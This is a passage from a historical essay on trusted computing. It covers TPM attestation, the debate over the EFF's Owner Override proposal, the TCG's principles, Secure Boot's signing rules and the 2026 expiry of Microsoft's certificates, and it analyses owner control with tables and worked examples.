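The weak physical protection matters because attestation depends on a private key staying inside the chip. An owner who extracts a certified attestation key can use ordinary software to sign any measurements she likes. The certificate remains valid, so the verifier cannot detect the forgery unless it learns about the theft and rejects the key. If the owner is the adversary, she also has physical access to the chip for as long as she needs.

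The 2002 chips came with no strong claim of resistance to such an attacker. In July the American Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme (2002) certified a document setting out security requirements for TPMs, at level 3 of 7 with some additions. Safford noted that physical tamper resistance was not a goal. At Dartmouth College, MacDonald, Smith and colleagues used the chip to protect a Linux PC and called the result "more powerful but less secure than higher-end devices" (*Bear*, 2003).

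How much this limits a service depends on what the service wants to stop. One extracted key is enough to defeat a film company's copy protection, but a bank that requires a particular browser is hardly affected if one customer cheats, because nearly all the others still have to comply. Safford's point is therefore good evidence that the chip was poorly suited to DRM, but it does not reassure ordinary owners.

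### The predictions after two decades

Anderson also predicted harm to free software. The GNU General Public License, or GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to let others modify it. He expected a company to produce an approved version of Linux and sell the certificates needed to use it with trusted services. Users could still alter the code, but the altered version would have no certificate. In June 2002 he wrote that this "may" undermine the GPL, and by 2003 he wrote that it "will". Safford replied that the alliance certified no code and that the chip worked without certificates. In January 2003 IBM released a Linux driver for the chip under the GPL, as Safford announced in a message forwarded in *Open Source TCPA driver and white papers* (Metzger, 2003).

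The table separates what the specification did from what its critics expected.

| Charge | The 2002 chip specification | What software could add | What was speculation | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip runs the start-up | It stored measurements and answered requests | Start-up software could refuse unapproved programs | That the chip itself would decide | TPMs remain passive; Secure Boot does the blocking |
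| Approved and revoked lists | It had none | Each server could list the measurements it accepted | One central list for all PCs | Verifiers keep their own lists |
| Files closed to rival programs | It could seal keys to measured software | A word processor could withhold file keys from rivals | That Microsoft would do this with Word | Microsoft never shipped the nexus, and TPM-based lock-in did not spread |
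| Revocable documents | It had no secure clock or revocation list | A program could ask a server before opening a file | A worldwide list open to court orders | Companies restrict their own files; no worldwide list appeared |
| Altered free software shut out | It required no certificate for code | A server could reject unfamiliar measurements | A paid certificate for approved Linux | Linux supports TPMs, but some phone apps reject altered systems |
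| Switching off becomes intolerable | The owner could disable the chip | A service could demand attestation | That this would happen on PCs by 2008 | It did not happen by then |

Ryan (2009), in *Introduction to the TPM 1.2*, puts the number of TPM chips at 100 million, mostly in high-end laptops, and lists disk encryption among their uses. But Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, acknowledge that problems had held back large-scale adoption for more than a decade.

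Stallman revised his verdict twice. In a 2015 postscript he called the TPM "a total failure" as a platform for checking DRM by remote attestation, and concluded that the chips then in PCs were not dangerous. In 2022 he wrote that the newer TPM 2.0 did support attestation and that the threat had become "terrifyingly real". The older chips could also sign attestation reports, known as quotes, so the ability was not new. His stronger evidence was that Google's integrity check already kept some banking apps from running on phones with GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android.

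Publishers also found ways to restrict owners without attestation. Rapoza (2005), in *Dont Trust Trusted Computing*, described a copy-protection program that Sony had hidden on customers' PCs and a feature of the coming Windows Vista that would block or degrade films on unapproved monitors. The critics had therefore judged the companies' motives fairly well but had associated them too closely with one chip.

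### Can one condemn a tool for one of its uses?

Safford compared the critics to governments that wanted to ban encryption because terrorists could use it. He argued that trusted computing can make any application more secure, good or bad, so people who dislike DRM should argue against DRM itself. He valued the chip because no virus could steal a private key stored inside it. That protection is real but incomplete, since a virus in control of the PC might still get the chip to use the key.

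Safford's examples support key storage and sealed storage, which few people wanted to abolish. They give less support to attestation, and Safford said that most applications did not need to prove anything to a third party. Stallman explained the difference with GPG, a free encryption program. Someone who decrypts a message with GPG has an ordinary document that she can copy or forward. With treacherous computing, she could read the text, but the sender would control what else she did with it.

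AARG!Anonymous made a better case for attestation itself. Trade depends on people being able to show that they will keep their promises. A customer who can prove that her player won't copy a film may get a film that the distributor would otherwise have withheld, and in that case she benefits from being able to commit to not copying it.

But she gains only if the distributor would have refused her without the proof. If it would have sold her the film anyway, attestation leaves her worse off, because the distributor can now add a condition it could not enforce before. Attestation shifts bargaining power in this way even if nobody designed the chip to do so. Anderson made a similar point about privacy in June 2002, when he argued that the apparent symmetry of the technology "breaks rapidly" in real applications. His example was employees who have little choice but to consent when their employer's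 medical insurance scheme demands access to their records.

Safford's argument is thus a good reason not to ban the chip, but it does not settle which functions the chip should have. Years earlier, Gilmore had advised the industry to separate features that protect owners from third parties from those that protect third parties from owners, so that buyers could accept the first without the second. AARG!Anonymous doubted that anyone could separate them, because a key locked inside a chip serves both purposes.

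One contributor to the list proposed giving owners the chip's private key. AARG!Anonymous (2002), in *RE: Challenge to David Wagner on TCPA*, replied that an owner with the key could forge any report, making the reports useless to everyone else. The EFF proposed keeping the key locked in the chip but giving owners more control over what it signed.

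## 2002 to 2004: the proposal to let owners override attestation

The EFF's proposal grew out of a meeting in October 2002 with people from Intel and from the alliance that had specified the TPM. They asked how to redesign trusted computing so that it mainly helped users trust their own computers. Seth Schoen, the EFF's staff technologist, sketched an answer he called Owner Override, and Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* reproduced the sketch the next day.

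In this first version, Schoen wanted an owner to be able to override a program that used sealed storage to lock her documents to itself. He noted that the mechanism he needed was already in the designs, because both the TPM and Palladium had to recognise when a command came from a physical action at the machine, so that a virus could not pose as a person and switch off a protection. Some operations already required someone to be at the machine, and Schoen saw no reason why overriding security should not be one of them.

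By October 2003, when the EFF published his longer critique, Schoen was proposing an override for attestation instead of sealed files. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, a column in the December 2003 issue of Linux Journal, he asked the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) to add one function to its specification. It would let an owner who was physically present make the TPM sign a quote as if its PCRs held values she chose.

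### How the override would work

In the earlier toy example, the register holds 23 when the PC runs the original kernel and 18 when it runs the altered one. Suppose the owner altered the kernel herself, and her bank accepts only 23. Schoen left the commands and screens to a TCG committee, but an overridden quote would go roughly like this:

1. The bank sends a fresh random number.
2. The owner enters her owner's password, confirms with a physical action at the machine, and asks for a quote with the value 23.
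3. The TPM ignores the real value, 18, and signs 23 together with the random number. It uses the same format and the same attestation key as for a true quote.
4. She sends the quote with the measurement log of an unaltered machine. The bank recomputes 23 from the log and accepts it.

The key never leaves the chip, and a virus cannot carry out step 2 because that step requires a person to act physically. If a virus had altered the kernel, the owner would have no reason to use the override, and the bank would see 18.

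An ordinary quote lets the bank check whether anyone has changed the software. Schoen explained that with the override, the bank could still detect changes made without the owner's knowledge. Owners could conceal their own changes, as they already could on any PC without a TPM.

### What a verifier would learn

In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 customers with one PC each. Of these PCs, 900 run the approved software unaltered, 40 have a virus that changed it, and 60 have owners who changed it on purpose. Those 60 owners use the override, and nobody else does.

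| | Reports that match | Reports that don't match | What the bank can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attestation | 1,000 | 0 | Nothing, because any program can claim to be the approved one |
| Attestation | 900 | 100 | The 900 are unaltered, and the 100 are a mixture of infected and deliberately altered PCs |
| Attestation with the override | 960 | 40 | The 40 are infected, and the 960 include an unknown number of deliberately altered PCs |

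Under ordinary attestation, a bank that rejects every mismatch blocks the 40 infected PCs but also turns away 60 customers who have no virus. It might recognise a few of these customers from their measurement logs if they run a well-known rival program, but a program that an owner compiled herself is as unfamiliar to the bank as a virus. With the override, the bank blocks only the infected PCs.

In the same example, a game company would prefer ordinary attestation if the 60 owners had changed the software to cheat, because it would catch all of them, while the override would let them in.

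The override also takes some protection away from the 60 owners. Suppose 5 of their PCs later catch a virus. The owners keep asking for the approved values, so the bank still sees 960 matches and misses the 5 infections. To avoid this, the TPM would have to check, before signing the substitute values, that the machine was still in the state its owner had chosen. Schoen's description doesn't include this check, although an owner could ask for a true quote first and check it on another device.

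### What owners would give up

Schoen conceded that the override would rule out the uses of attestation against owners that he had found reasonable. Game companies could not use attestation to stop cheating, and research projects such as SETI@home could neither rely on results from volunteers' PCs nor keep data secret from the volunteers. Security policies meant to protect people from their own mistakes would stay hard to enforce, and owners would miss any benefits they might have gained from strict copy protection.

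Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, gives an example in which nobody wants a monopoly. Netrek is an old open-source online game whose developers want anyone to be able to write a compatible version. They also want to prevent cheating, so its servers accept only copies that the developers have approved. Players can read and change the source code, but they can't join a game with their modified copy. Netrek's check ran in software, and a determined player could defeat it. Schoen notes that a TPM would raise the same conflict.

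Companies in the TCG described another use for attestation. One firm might send trade secrets to another under a contract that limits copying, and the sender could use attestation to check that the recipient's PCs enforced the limit. The override would let the recipient break the agreement unnoticed. Schoen thought the market for this use of attestation was mostly speculative.

In an October 2003 blog post, *Owner Override*, the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold called the proposal "over-inclusive" because it would disable every service that treats malicious users as a threat. He was fairly critical of DRM but did not want to exclude it from trusted computing altogether. Two months later, in *Owner Override and Distributed Computing* (2003), he pointed to detailed accounts of how the proposal would harm projects that need to identify and exclude malicious participants.

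Schoen replied that PCs had never been able to do these things, so owners would lose nothing they already had. More fundamentally, he argued that an owner can benefit from being unable to prove what she runs. *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (Schoen 2003) compares this to the secret ballot, following the economist Thomas Schelling. If a voter cannot prove how he voted, nobody can effectively threaten him or pay him for his vote. Similarly, a bank cannot effectively pressure a customer to use a particular browser if it cannot check which one she runs.

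The override would also have to be nearly universal to work. The secret ballot protects voters because it is mandatory. If some manufacturers sold TPMs without the override, and their certificates showed the difference, the bank could accept only those chips. Customers would then face the same pressure to buy them that Schoen expected attestation itself to create. A single manufacturer could not offer much protection by adding the override alone, so it makes sense that Schoen asked for it to be in the TCG's specification.

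### Is it like letting anyone forge a certificate?

In October 2003, Unlimited Freedom's blog post *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* praised much of Schoen's analysis but rejected his solution. The blogger compared it to fixing the limitations of cryptographic certificates "by allowing anyone to forge them". A browser can use a certificate to recognise a bank's website only because impostors can't forge one. The blogger thought that if owners could forge attestation quotes, the EFF might as well ask the industry to remove attestation.

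The comparison doesn't account for who forges the attestation. A company that checks its own servers for viruses has no reason to deceive itself, and a virus cannot use the override. The cryptographer David Wagner called this kind of check owner-directed attestation. He thought the real controversy was over attestation directed by a third party, which he said the override basically converts into the owner-directed kind.

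But the blogger's objection has more force than Wagner's distinction suggests. Schoen (2003), in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, a mailing-list message that quotes Wagner, describes an attack on his own proposal:

1. A virus replaces the browser on a customer's PC with one that connects to an attacker's PC instead of the bank.
2. The attacker's PC contacts the bank, which asks for a quote and sends a random number. The attacker passes the request to the customer's PC.
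3. The customer trusts her bank, so she lets her PC send a true quote, which shows that someone has tampered with the software. The attacker throws it away.
4. The attacker uses the override on his own TPM to sign the measurements of a clean PC together with the bank's random number.
5. The bank accepts this quote and agrees an encryption key with the attacker's PC. He can now read and change everything that passes between the customer and the bank.

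Without the override, the attacker would fail at step 4, because his own TPM would report the software he was using to intercept the connection. The manufacturer's certificate proves only that a genuine TPM signed the quote, which is no longer enough once any owner can make a genuine TPM sign anything. In the invented example, an attacker who controlled the 40 infected PCs could make the bank see 1,000 matches by pressing the button 40 times.

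The bank can prevent this if it already knows which TPM belongs to which customer, for example if each customer registered her PC's key at a branch. It would then reject a quote from the attacker's chip. A company's IT department can record the keys of all its PCs before handing them out. Schoen considered this extra work justified in exchange for TPMs that nobody could use against their owners, but he admitted that it might make attestation less useful for some purposes.

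So Owner Override would have worked for verifiers that already knew the machines they were checking. But it would have made attestation nearly worthless to a website that deals with strangers, as the blogger rightly argued. Schoen could accept that result because such websites were the verifiers he most wanted to weaken. Still, the claim that the override preserved the security benefits of attestation was too broad.

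### Whether attestation was the right target

The blogger also accused the EFF of blaming the wrong feature for lock-in, arguing that it should have opposed sealed storage as well if it was worried about programs locking out their rivals.

Schoen had called attestation the linchpin, and he was right about films sent from a distributor's server, because sealed storage protects a copy only after an approved player has received it.

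A word processor is different because its user creates the documents on her own PC, and the program can seal them to itself without contacting a server. Attestation still helps the publisher, since the program can use it to check that the TPM is real rather than imitated in software. Without that check, an expert user could run the word processor with an imitation TPM and read out the keys. She would have to do this before writing her documents, though, because an imitation cannot unseal what a real chip has sealed.

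Bechtold raised a similar problem. He called the override "under-inclusive" as well as over-inclusive, because a service could deal only with programs that know a certain secret, and sealed storage could tie that secret to the approved program. He thought there might be ways around this, but that the average user would find them hard.

The October 2002 sketch would have let an owner open sealed files, while the 2003 proposal that replaced it gave her control only over attestation quotes. An owner would have needed both powers to avoid both kinds of lock-in.

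The blogger also objected more generally that the EFF assumed services would exist on the same terms without attestation, when attestation might make new services profitable. The blogger considered lock-in acceptable if buyers knew about it in advance, just as holidaymakers accept that they can eat only at local restaurants. Schoen's comments to Intel contain a good answer. Someone who uses an unusual operating system may lose services she already has because enough other people agreed to attest, though she never accepted the bargain and gets nothing from it.

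### The person at the keyboard, and the law

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed the 2002 sketch on his blog, Freedom to Tinker. He found it interesting but objected that "physical presence is not enough", because people other than the owner often get access to a machine, and a colleague or a thief could press the button too. The 2003 version addressed much of this objection by also requiring the owner's credentials. This also prevented employees from overriding their employer's policy on a company PC, since the company would hold the credentials. By then Felten had warmed to the idea, and he wrote in his blog post *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) that it would largely eliminate the downside of trusted computing while preserving most of its security benefits.

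The credentials do not help if someone tricks the real owner into using them. Manufacturers told Schoen that it would be hard to design an override that was both easy to use and resistant to this kind of deception. A virus might display a message telling the owner to press the button to repair her connection to the bank. If 10 of the 40 owners with infected PCs obeyed, the bank would see 970 matches, 10 of them from infected PCs. Schoen doubted that any technical design could avoid the problem. Preventing owners from being fooled this way means limiting their control over the chip, and those limits can also be used against them.

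Bechtold also suspected that an override might sometimes be illegal. American and European copyright laws restricted circumventing copy protection, and an owner who misreported which film player she was using might be breaking those laws. He did not analyze a specific case.

The same laws gave owners a reason to want an official override. A reader of Felten's blog, Freedom to Tinker, asked why anyone needed the TCG's help, when people had modified game consoles within weeks of their release and could presumably do the same to a TPM. A commenter replied that hardware attacks cost far more than software attacks and might become harder as chips improved. The commenter added that selling the modification might violate American copyright law, and that owners should not have to attack their own computers to control them.

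### Rules on when a service may refuse

Bechtold proposed instead to keep attestation accurate and restrict how verifiers could use it. Under his "integrity metrics misuse regulation", a service could require accurate attestation and refuse a customer for security reasons, but not to keep out a competitor. For example, AOL could not block Yahoo's chat program from its instant-messaging service if the program was just as secure.

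Bechtold took the idea from the 2002 settlement of the American antitrust case against Microsoft. The settlement required Microsoft to share technical information with competitors but let it withhold details of its security and DRM technology, unless it did so merely to block competition. The court that approved the settlement had recognised that a company might use security as a pretext, and Bechtold saw the same danger in his own rule. He also thought that countries such as the United States were unlikely to adopt it soon. He did not choose between the two approaches, but guessed that lawyers would prefer the regulation and technologists the override.

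Under the rule, a game company could still have excluded cheats and a research project could still have rejected false results, which the override would have prevented. In the invented example, though, somebody would have had to decide whether each of the 60 deliberately altered PCs was as secure as the approved ones. Schoen explained in his 2004 comments why that is a problem even for honest companies.

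Schoen's example was Samba, a free program that works with Microsoft's file servers. Its developers had studied Microsoft's protocol and written their own version at their own expense, without needing Microsoft to do anything. If the servers required attestation, Samba would be useless until a server's operator examined it and added it to the list of accepted programs. Schoen estimated that proving a new platform to be as secure as an old one could cost millions of dollars, depending on what the verifier wanted to know. Attestation would shift part of the cost of compatibility to server operators, who have the least reason to pay it. Programs with few users would then get little support and lose more users. In a January 2005 post for Stanford CIS, Bechtold called this a powerful argument and said he had found no good response to it.

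### Attesting to properties

A related idea was to report what the software does instead of which software it is. A certifier tests a program and signs a statement linking its measurement to a property, such as keeping passwords hidden from other programs. The device, or an intermediary that the bank trusts, then reports the property but not the measurement. The bank never learns which browser the customer uses, so it cannot favour one over another with the same property.

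Suppose 50 of the 60 owners in the invented example had installed a rival browser with the right certificate, and the other 10 had compiled their own. The bank would accept 950 PCs and reject 50, including all 40 infected ones. Owners would fare better than under ordinary attestation, and nobody would have to misreport anything.

Property-based attestation requires someone to pay the certifier, which a large company can afford but the 10 people who compiled their own browsers probably can't. The bank also chooses the properties and decides which certifiers to trust. A film company could require players to prevent copying, and every player with that property would restrict the owner in the same way. The owner can choose among programs, but only those that meet the verifier's requirements.

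The TCG encouraged "open, objective certification" of the properties of measured components but deliberately created no central authority to provide it. Bechtold wondered whether the market would end up with a single authority anyway.

### Changing the chip in other ways

Some of the companies' objections concerned Owner Override in particular, so Schoen's 2004 comments offered the TCG several other changes to the TPM.

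Nikita Borisov had suggested giving the owner the private attestation key, or letting her generate it outside the chip and load a copy. Schoen thought this would have much the same effect as the override and require fewer changes to the TPM.

The TCG could also remove attestation and keep sealed storage, which is close to what the Unlimited Freedom blogger had recommended. The owner would start her PC from a trusted disc and seal a secret key to the software then running. To check the PC later, another computer would send it a random number to sign with that key. Only the unaltered PC could unseal the key and answer. The owner's own computers could rely on the answer because she knew which software she had sealed the key to, but a bank would have to trust her about that.

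Another option would let only registered organisations verify a TPM, after making arrangements with its owner offline. Two companies with a contract could then trust each other's PCs, but a software publisher could not demand quotes from the public. Schoen had no specific mechanism for this yet.

Schoen's most unusual suggestion was to make quotes slow to check. The TPM would mix a random number into the PCR values before signing and keep that number secret, so the verifier would have to try possible numbers until one fitted the signature. If each check took one processor an hour (an invented figure), a company checking 20 PCs at a business partner would need 20 processor-hours, while a website checking a million visitors a day would need more than 41,000 processors running constantly. A rich verifier could split the search among many computers, so he preferred a type of puzzle whose steps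 must be done in order, which would take a long time however many computers the verifier owned.

Slow checking also has drawbacks for owners. If a bank takes an hour to detect a virus on a customer's computer, she will already have typed her password. The website could also check each customer once and then recognise her another way, and Schoen acknowledged that the rest of the TPM's design might make such shortcuts hard to prevent.

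He reported that some TCG members found suggestions like these absurd because they made trust harder to establish. He thought the members assumed that making a device easier to trust was always good, but he believed it was sometimes harmful.

### Intel's policy on owner choice

Intel responded to the criticism with a draft policy on how others should use its LaGrande Technology (LT), which was to provide the processor features that a system like NGSCB needed. The draft *LaGrande Technology Policy*, released for comment in autumn 2003, stated that a PC's owner must be able to choose whether to "opt in" and should keep control of the functions as far as feasible. It also limited the endorsement key to creating other keys, and allowed personal information in a credential only with its owner's informed consent.

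Bechtold (2003), in *Intel LaGrande Policy Draft*, liked many of these goals but shared Schoen's doubt that opting in is much of a choice when a service requires it. Schoen, commenting for the EFF on December 31, 2003, objected that Intel treated control as the ability to switch features on and off. He argued that being able to turn a computer off is not enough to control it, because people also expect to install and remove programs, make backups and examine what their software is doing.

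Attestation could put a PC's owner at risk even if every quote was accurate. Schoen described a spyware program that uses attestation to set up an encrypted channel to its maker, who then knows that the program is unaltered and that no other software on the PC can read the channel. The program could collect personal data in sealed storage and send it in small amounts disguised as update checks. The owner could see that it was sending something but not what, and if she blocked the channel, the program could stop working. Owner Override would weaken this scheme, because the maker could no longer be sure that the program at the other end was its own.

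Schoen's main complaint was that Intel could not enforce the policy. He contrasted the policy with the licence for a copy-protection technology that Intel had developed with four electronics companies. That licence was a 49-page contract that legally bound manufacturers to restrict what their customers could do with films and music. Schoen asked why Intel could not impose similar terms to protect customers.

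### What the TCG adopted and what it refused

The TCG did change the TPM to protect privacy. Version 1.2 of the specification introduced direct anonymous attestation, which lets a chip prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is or relying on an outside certificate authority. But each verifier can attach a name to its requests, and verifiers that use the same name can tell when they are dealing with the same chip. The owner can see this and refuse, but Schoen pointed out that an owner who refuses may again lose the service.

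The TCG chose to address coercion by publishing principles. In the draft that Schoen reviewed in October 2004, it condemned forcing people to use the TPM except where this was "completely appropriate". As an example, it said that a bank "that did not insist on remote attestation might not stay solvent for long". Schoen replied that no banks insisted on it at the time, and that nearly every company describes its controversial decisions as necessary for its survival. He also asked who was entitled to hear the "clearly-articulated security goals" that could justify rejecting a program, since a company might explain its goals only to its own engineers.

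In 2005 the TCG published version 1.0, dated May. Schneier's *Trusted Computing Best Practices* reproduces its six principles, which cover security, privacy, interoperability, portability of data, ease of use and "controllability". Under the last, each owner should have effective control over the TPM's functions and should have to opt in. According to the published text, coercion to force the use of a TPM "is not an appropriate use of the TCG technology". Security goals must also be "clearly-disclosed and publicly-available", which partly answers Schoen's question.

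Another gap was that new obstacles to compatibility were acceptable if they served "security". Schneier asked whether that meant protecting users from viruses, film companies from copying, or software companies from competitors. The TCG defined the owner as the owner of the system whose policy the TPM helps to carry out. In a 2005 review for Stanford CIS, Bechtold warned that phone network operators might claim to be the owner and treat the person who bought the phone as a mere user. The definition would have mattered just as much for Owner Override, because an operator that counted as the owner would have held the power to misreport the phone's state.

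The TCG admitted that it could do little to stop a determined manufacturer from ignoring the principles, and said that preventing coercion was outside its scope. Ross Anderson argued at a conference in Berlin in January 2005 that the TCG should have organised itself to own the necessary patents, so that it could set conditions in its licences. Bechtold doubted that the member companies would have agreed to pool their patents. He thought the principles might be the best the TCG could do given how it was organised.

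Schneier hoped that governments would enforce the principles by requiring the computers they bought to comply. He also accused Microsoft of delaying the document and limiting it to systems with a TPM so that it would not apply to Windows Vista. The delay is documented, since the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) had a draft by autumn 2003, but Schneier inferred the motive. The TCG later extended the principles to all its specifications, including those for software alone, according to its list of later versions.

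None of this gave owners the power to misreport. Schoen had already written in his Linux Journal column that the companies "have resisted the Owner Override idea", and at the end of 2003 he reported that no manufacturer had shown much interest in either the override or the plan to give owners the key. The TCG's later TPM specification lets an owner refuse to provide a quote but not choose its contents.

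## 2011 to 2024: Secure Boot, enclaves and attestation by cloud operators

In September 2011 the argument over who controls a PC shifted from what the machine reports to what software it can start, after Microsoft announced that any computer sold with the Windows 8 logo must have Secure Boot enabled. A PC with Secure Boot enabled starts only operating systems that an approved signer has signed.

Secure Boot is part of UEFI, an industry standard for firmware, the built-in software that runs first when a PC starts. *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI*, by the Microsoft engineer Mangefeste, describes the keys Secure Boot uses. The manufacturer installs a platform key, and further keys determine who may change two lists in the firmware. One list holds the keys of approved signers, and the other identifies software to block. The firmware starts a boot loader only if it is signed with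 an approved key and isn't on the block list. The same test applies to code stored on graphics and network cards.

### Refusing software and reporting it

Microsoft planned to use Secure Boot and measured boot together. The firmware would block an unknown boot loader, the TPM would record what started, and antimalware software could send a quote to a remote verifier. But each mechanism can work without the other. Microsoft's *Secure Boot Overview* confirms that Secure Boot does not require a TPM, and Secure Boot by itself does not send data to anyone.

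In the earlier toy example, the TPM's register ends at 23 with the original kernel and at 18 with an altered one. If the owner alters the kernel herself and her bank accepts only 23, the two mechanisms combine like this:

| What the owner does | At start-up | Register | The bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original kernel | It starts | 23 | Accepts her |
| Alters the kernel but keeps the factory keys | The PC refuses it | None | Gets no quote |
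| Signs the altered kernel with her own key and approves that key | It starts | 18 | Rejects her |
| Turns Secure Boot off and runs the altered kernel | It starts | 18 | Rejects her |

An owner can therefore have full control over what software her computer starts and still be refused service by her bank. On a real PC, the TPM also records whether Secure Boot is on and which keys Secure Boot trusts, so a bank could reject her for changing those settings even if she kept the original kernel.

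### Microsoft's rules for PCs and ARM devices

On 20 September 2011 the Linux developer Matthew Garrett warned that a PC with only Microsoft's and the manufacturer's keys would not start an ordinary copy of Linux (mjg59, 2011, *UEFI secure booting*). No central authority signed software for UEFI, so Linux developers would have had to persuade every manufacturer to include their key. Garrett expected some manufacturers to provide a setting to turn Secure Boot off and others to omit it.

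Microsoft replied within days. Mangefeste wrote that "the customer is in control of their PC" and showed a Samsung tablet whose firmware let users turn Secure Boot off, but he left manufacturers to decide whether to offer that option. Garrett, in another post as mjg59 (2011), called the reply factually accurate but misleading, because control would pass from the user to Microsoft and the hardware makers. He added that owners who couldn't change the keys couldn't make their own PCs reject Windows.

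On 17 October the Free Software Foundation (2011), which Stallman founded, asked the public to sign a protest. In *Stand up for your freedom to install free software*, it accepted that Secure Boot could deserve its name if users could authorise the programs they wanted, but proposed calling it "restricted boot" if they could not. Sullivan (2012) reported in *Free Software Foundation recommendations for free operating system distributions considering Secure Boot* that by June 2012 more than 31,000 people and 25 organisations had pledged not to buy computers that prevented them from installing a free operating system.

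By January 2012, Microsoft's certification rules for ordinary PCs required manufacturers to let "a physically present user" disable Secure Boot in the firmware settings, according to the text quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 8 Secure Boot ARM Hardware* (2012). The rules forbade manufacturers to let software disable it. Manufacturers also had to offer a custom mode in which someone at the machine could add keys for other operating systems.

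The rules were the opposite for devices with ARM processors, the type used in most phones and tablets. According to the Software Freedom Law Center's *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears locks down ARM*, Microsoft prohibited custom mode and any option to turn Secure Boot off, so a Windows 8 tablet would never run another operating system. Sullivan accused Microsoft of deceiving the public, because the company had said earlier that the Windows 8 programme would not block other systems.

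The protests may have helped secure the PC rule, but Microsoft also had commercial reasons for it. Windows 7 did not support Secure Boot, and many businesses wanted to keep using it on new machines. Mangefeste mentioned people who wanted to run older operating systems. There was no older version of Windows for ARM tablets, and Microsoft had few tablet customers to lose.

### The signed shim

An off switch did not fully solve the problem for Linux. Newcomers would have had to change a firmware setting before they could try it, and Sullivan feared that software companies would describe this as disabling security. Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, proposed a way around the extra step:

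1. Fedora pays $99 to join a Microsoft developer programme and gets a signature on a very small boot loader called the shim.
2. The PC's firmware recognises the signature and starts the shim.
3. The shim contains Fedora's own key and uses it to check GRUB 2, the program that loads Linux.
4. Fedora can then update GRUB 2 and Linux, signing each version itself, without asking Microsoft each time.

After leaving Red Hat, Garrett released a signed shim that other distributions could use without getting a key from Microsoft, as Slashdot's *Matthew Garrett Makes Available Secure Bootloader For Linux Distros* reported. Someone at the machine could approve a distribution's key the first time they started that distribution. By September 2012, Garrett was saying in a talk, covered in Edge's *LSS* (2012), that Linux would run on Windows 8 PCs after all.

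The Free Software Foundation still objected to relying on Microsoft. At the time, a boot program could carry only one signature, so an owner who removed Microsoft's key could no longer start the official version of Fedora with Secure Boot on. Developers who wanted their own signature had to accept half a dozen contracts, provide notarised identification and agree to receive targeted advertising. The foundation recommended that distributions help people create and install their own keys instead.

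That would have made owners more independent, but the shim made it easier for most people to install Linux. Microsoft could still withdraw its approval, however. In August 2024 it released a Windows update that blocked old, insecure versions of the shim, and some people with both systems on one PC could no longer start Linux.

The 2012 rules gave PC owners three of the five powers over Secure Boot's check on startup software. They could switch the check off, install their own keys, and inspect which keys the firmware trusted. The other two powers, declining to send a report and sending a false one, did not apply because Secure Boot sends no reports. Owners of ARM devices could neither switch the check off nor install their own keys.

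Even on PCs, the first two powers depended on Microsoft's certification rules. In 2015, for Windows 10, Microsoft stopped requiring the off switch and let each manufacturer choose whether to include it. Most PCs still have one. Microsoft eventually relaxed its position on ARM, and AlmaLinux, another Linux distribution, now has a Microsoft-signed shim for ARM computers.

### What happened when the certificates expired

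Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates have begun to expire. According to *Microsoft 2011 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (Lukoshko, 2026), the certificate used to approve changes to the firmware's lists expired on 24 June 2026, and the one used to sign Linux shims expired on 27 June. A third, which Microsoft uses to sign the Windows boot loader, is valid until 19 October.

An expired Secure Boot certificate can no longer be used to sign new software, but firmware still accepts software signed with it earlier, so PCs kept working. Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* (2026) reported that the June expiry dates passed without mass failures.

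A PC without the replacement certificates, which date from 2023, will still receive ordinary Windows updates, but not fixes for newly discovered flaws in start-up software or additions to the list of blocked programs, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). Microsoft has been installing the new certificates through Windows updates, and was still extending the rollout in September. It has not published how many PCs lack them, so nobody outside the company can judge the size of the remaining problem.

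Some PCs first need new firmware from the manufacturer, which may not be available if the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) adds that unsupported versions of Windows will get the certificates only if their users have joined Microsoft's extended update programme.

Linux distributions prepared by signing their shims twice. AlmaLinux's current shim for ordinary PCs is signed under both the 2011 and 2023 certificates, so it starts on both old and updated firmware. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* describes a similar shim, released on 10 June. The single-signature limit that troubled the Free Software Foundation in 2012 no longer applies.

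Distributions will eventually ship new shims signed only with the 2023 certificate, and a PC that lacks it will refuse them. Lukoshko explains how owners can check their firmware and add the certificate. An owner whose PC no longer gets updates from its manufacturer may be able to run new shims with Secure Boot on only if the firmware lets her install keys. Otherwise, she may have to turn Secure Boot off.

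The replacement also changes what owners can choose to trust. Microsoft used one 2011 certificate to sign both boot loaders and the code on add-in cards, but has replaced it with a separate certificate for each. Microsoft notes that an owner can now accept a graphics card's code without also accepting every boot loader that Microsoft has signed for other companies.

### Germany asks for complete owner control

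Germany's Interior Ministry published the *Federal Government White Paper on Trusted Computing and Secure Boot* (2012) on 19 November 2012, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe, or FSFE (2012). The paper supported the technology in general, provided that owners stayed in control of it.

The government wanted owners to have "complete control", which it defined as being able to manage and monitor all the trusted computing systems in their devices. It wanted manufacturers to deliver devices with these systems off, and owners to be able to turn them off again later. It also wanted anyone who handed control to a third party, including the manufacturer, to do so knowingly. Microsoft's rules for PCs required Secure Boot to be on at delivery, which conflicted with the second demand, and its rules for ARM devices conflicted with nearly all of the government's demands.

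The government ruled out giving anyone outside the public administration even partial control of its own computers, citing public and national security. It did not want outsiders to control whether official machines were available. For private buyers, it only called on manufacturers to offer suitable devices.

In July 2013 Kirschner (2013), the FSFE's German coordinator, wrote to the consumer protection minister that he had seen no response from manufacturers. A government can set conditions in its own purchasing contracts, as Schneier had suggested in 2005, but the paper created no legal duty to sell such devices to the public.

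It also did little to stop services from pressuring owners to keep trusted computing on. The government said that turning it off must not affect software "that does not use trusted computing functions". A bank's program that demands attestation uses those functions, so the bank could still refuse to serve an owner who had turned them off.

### Doctorow on lockdown and certainty

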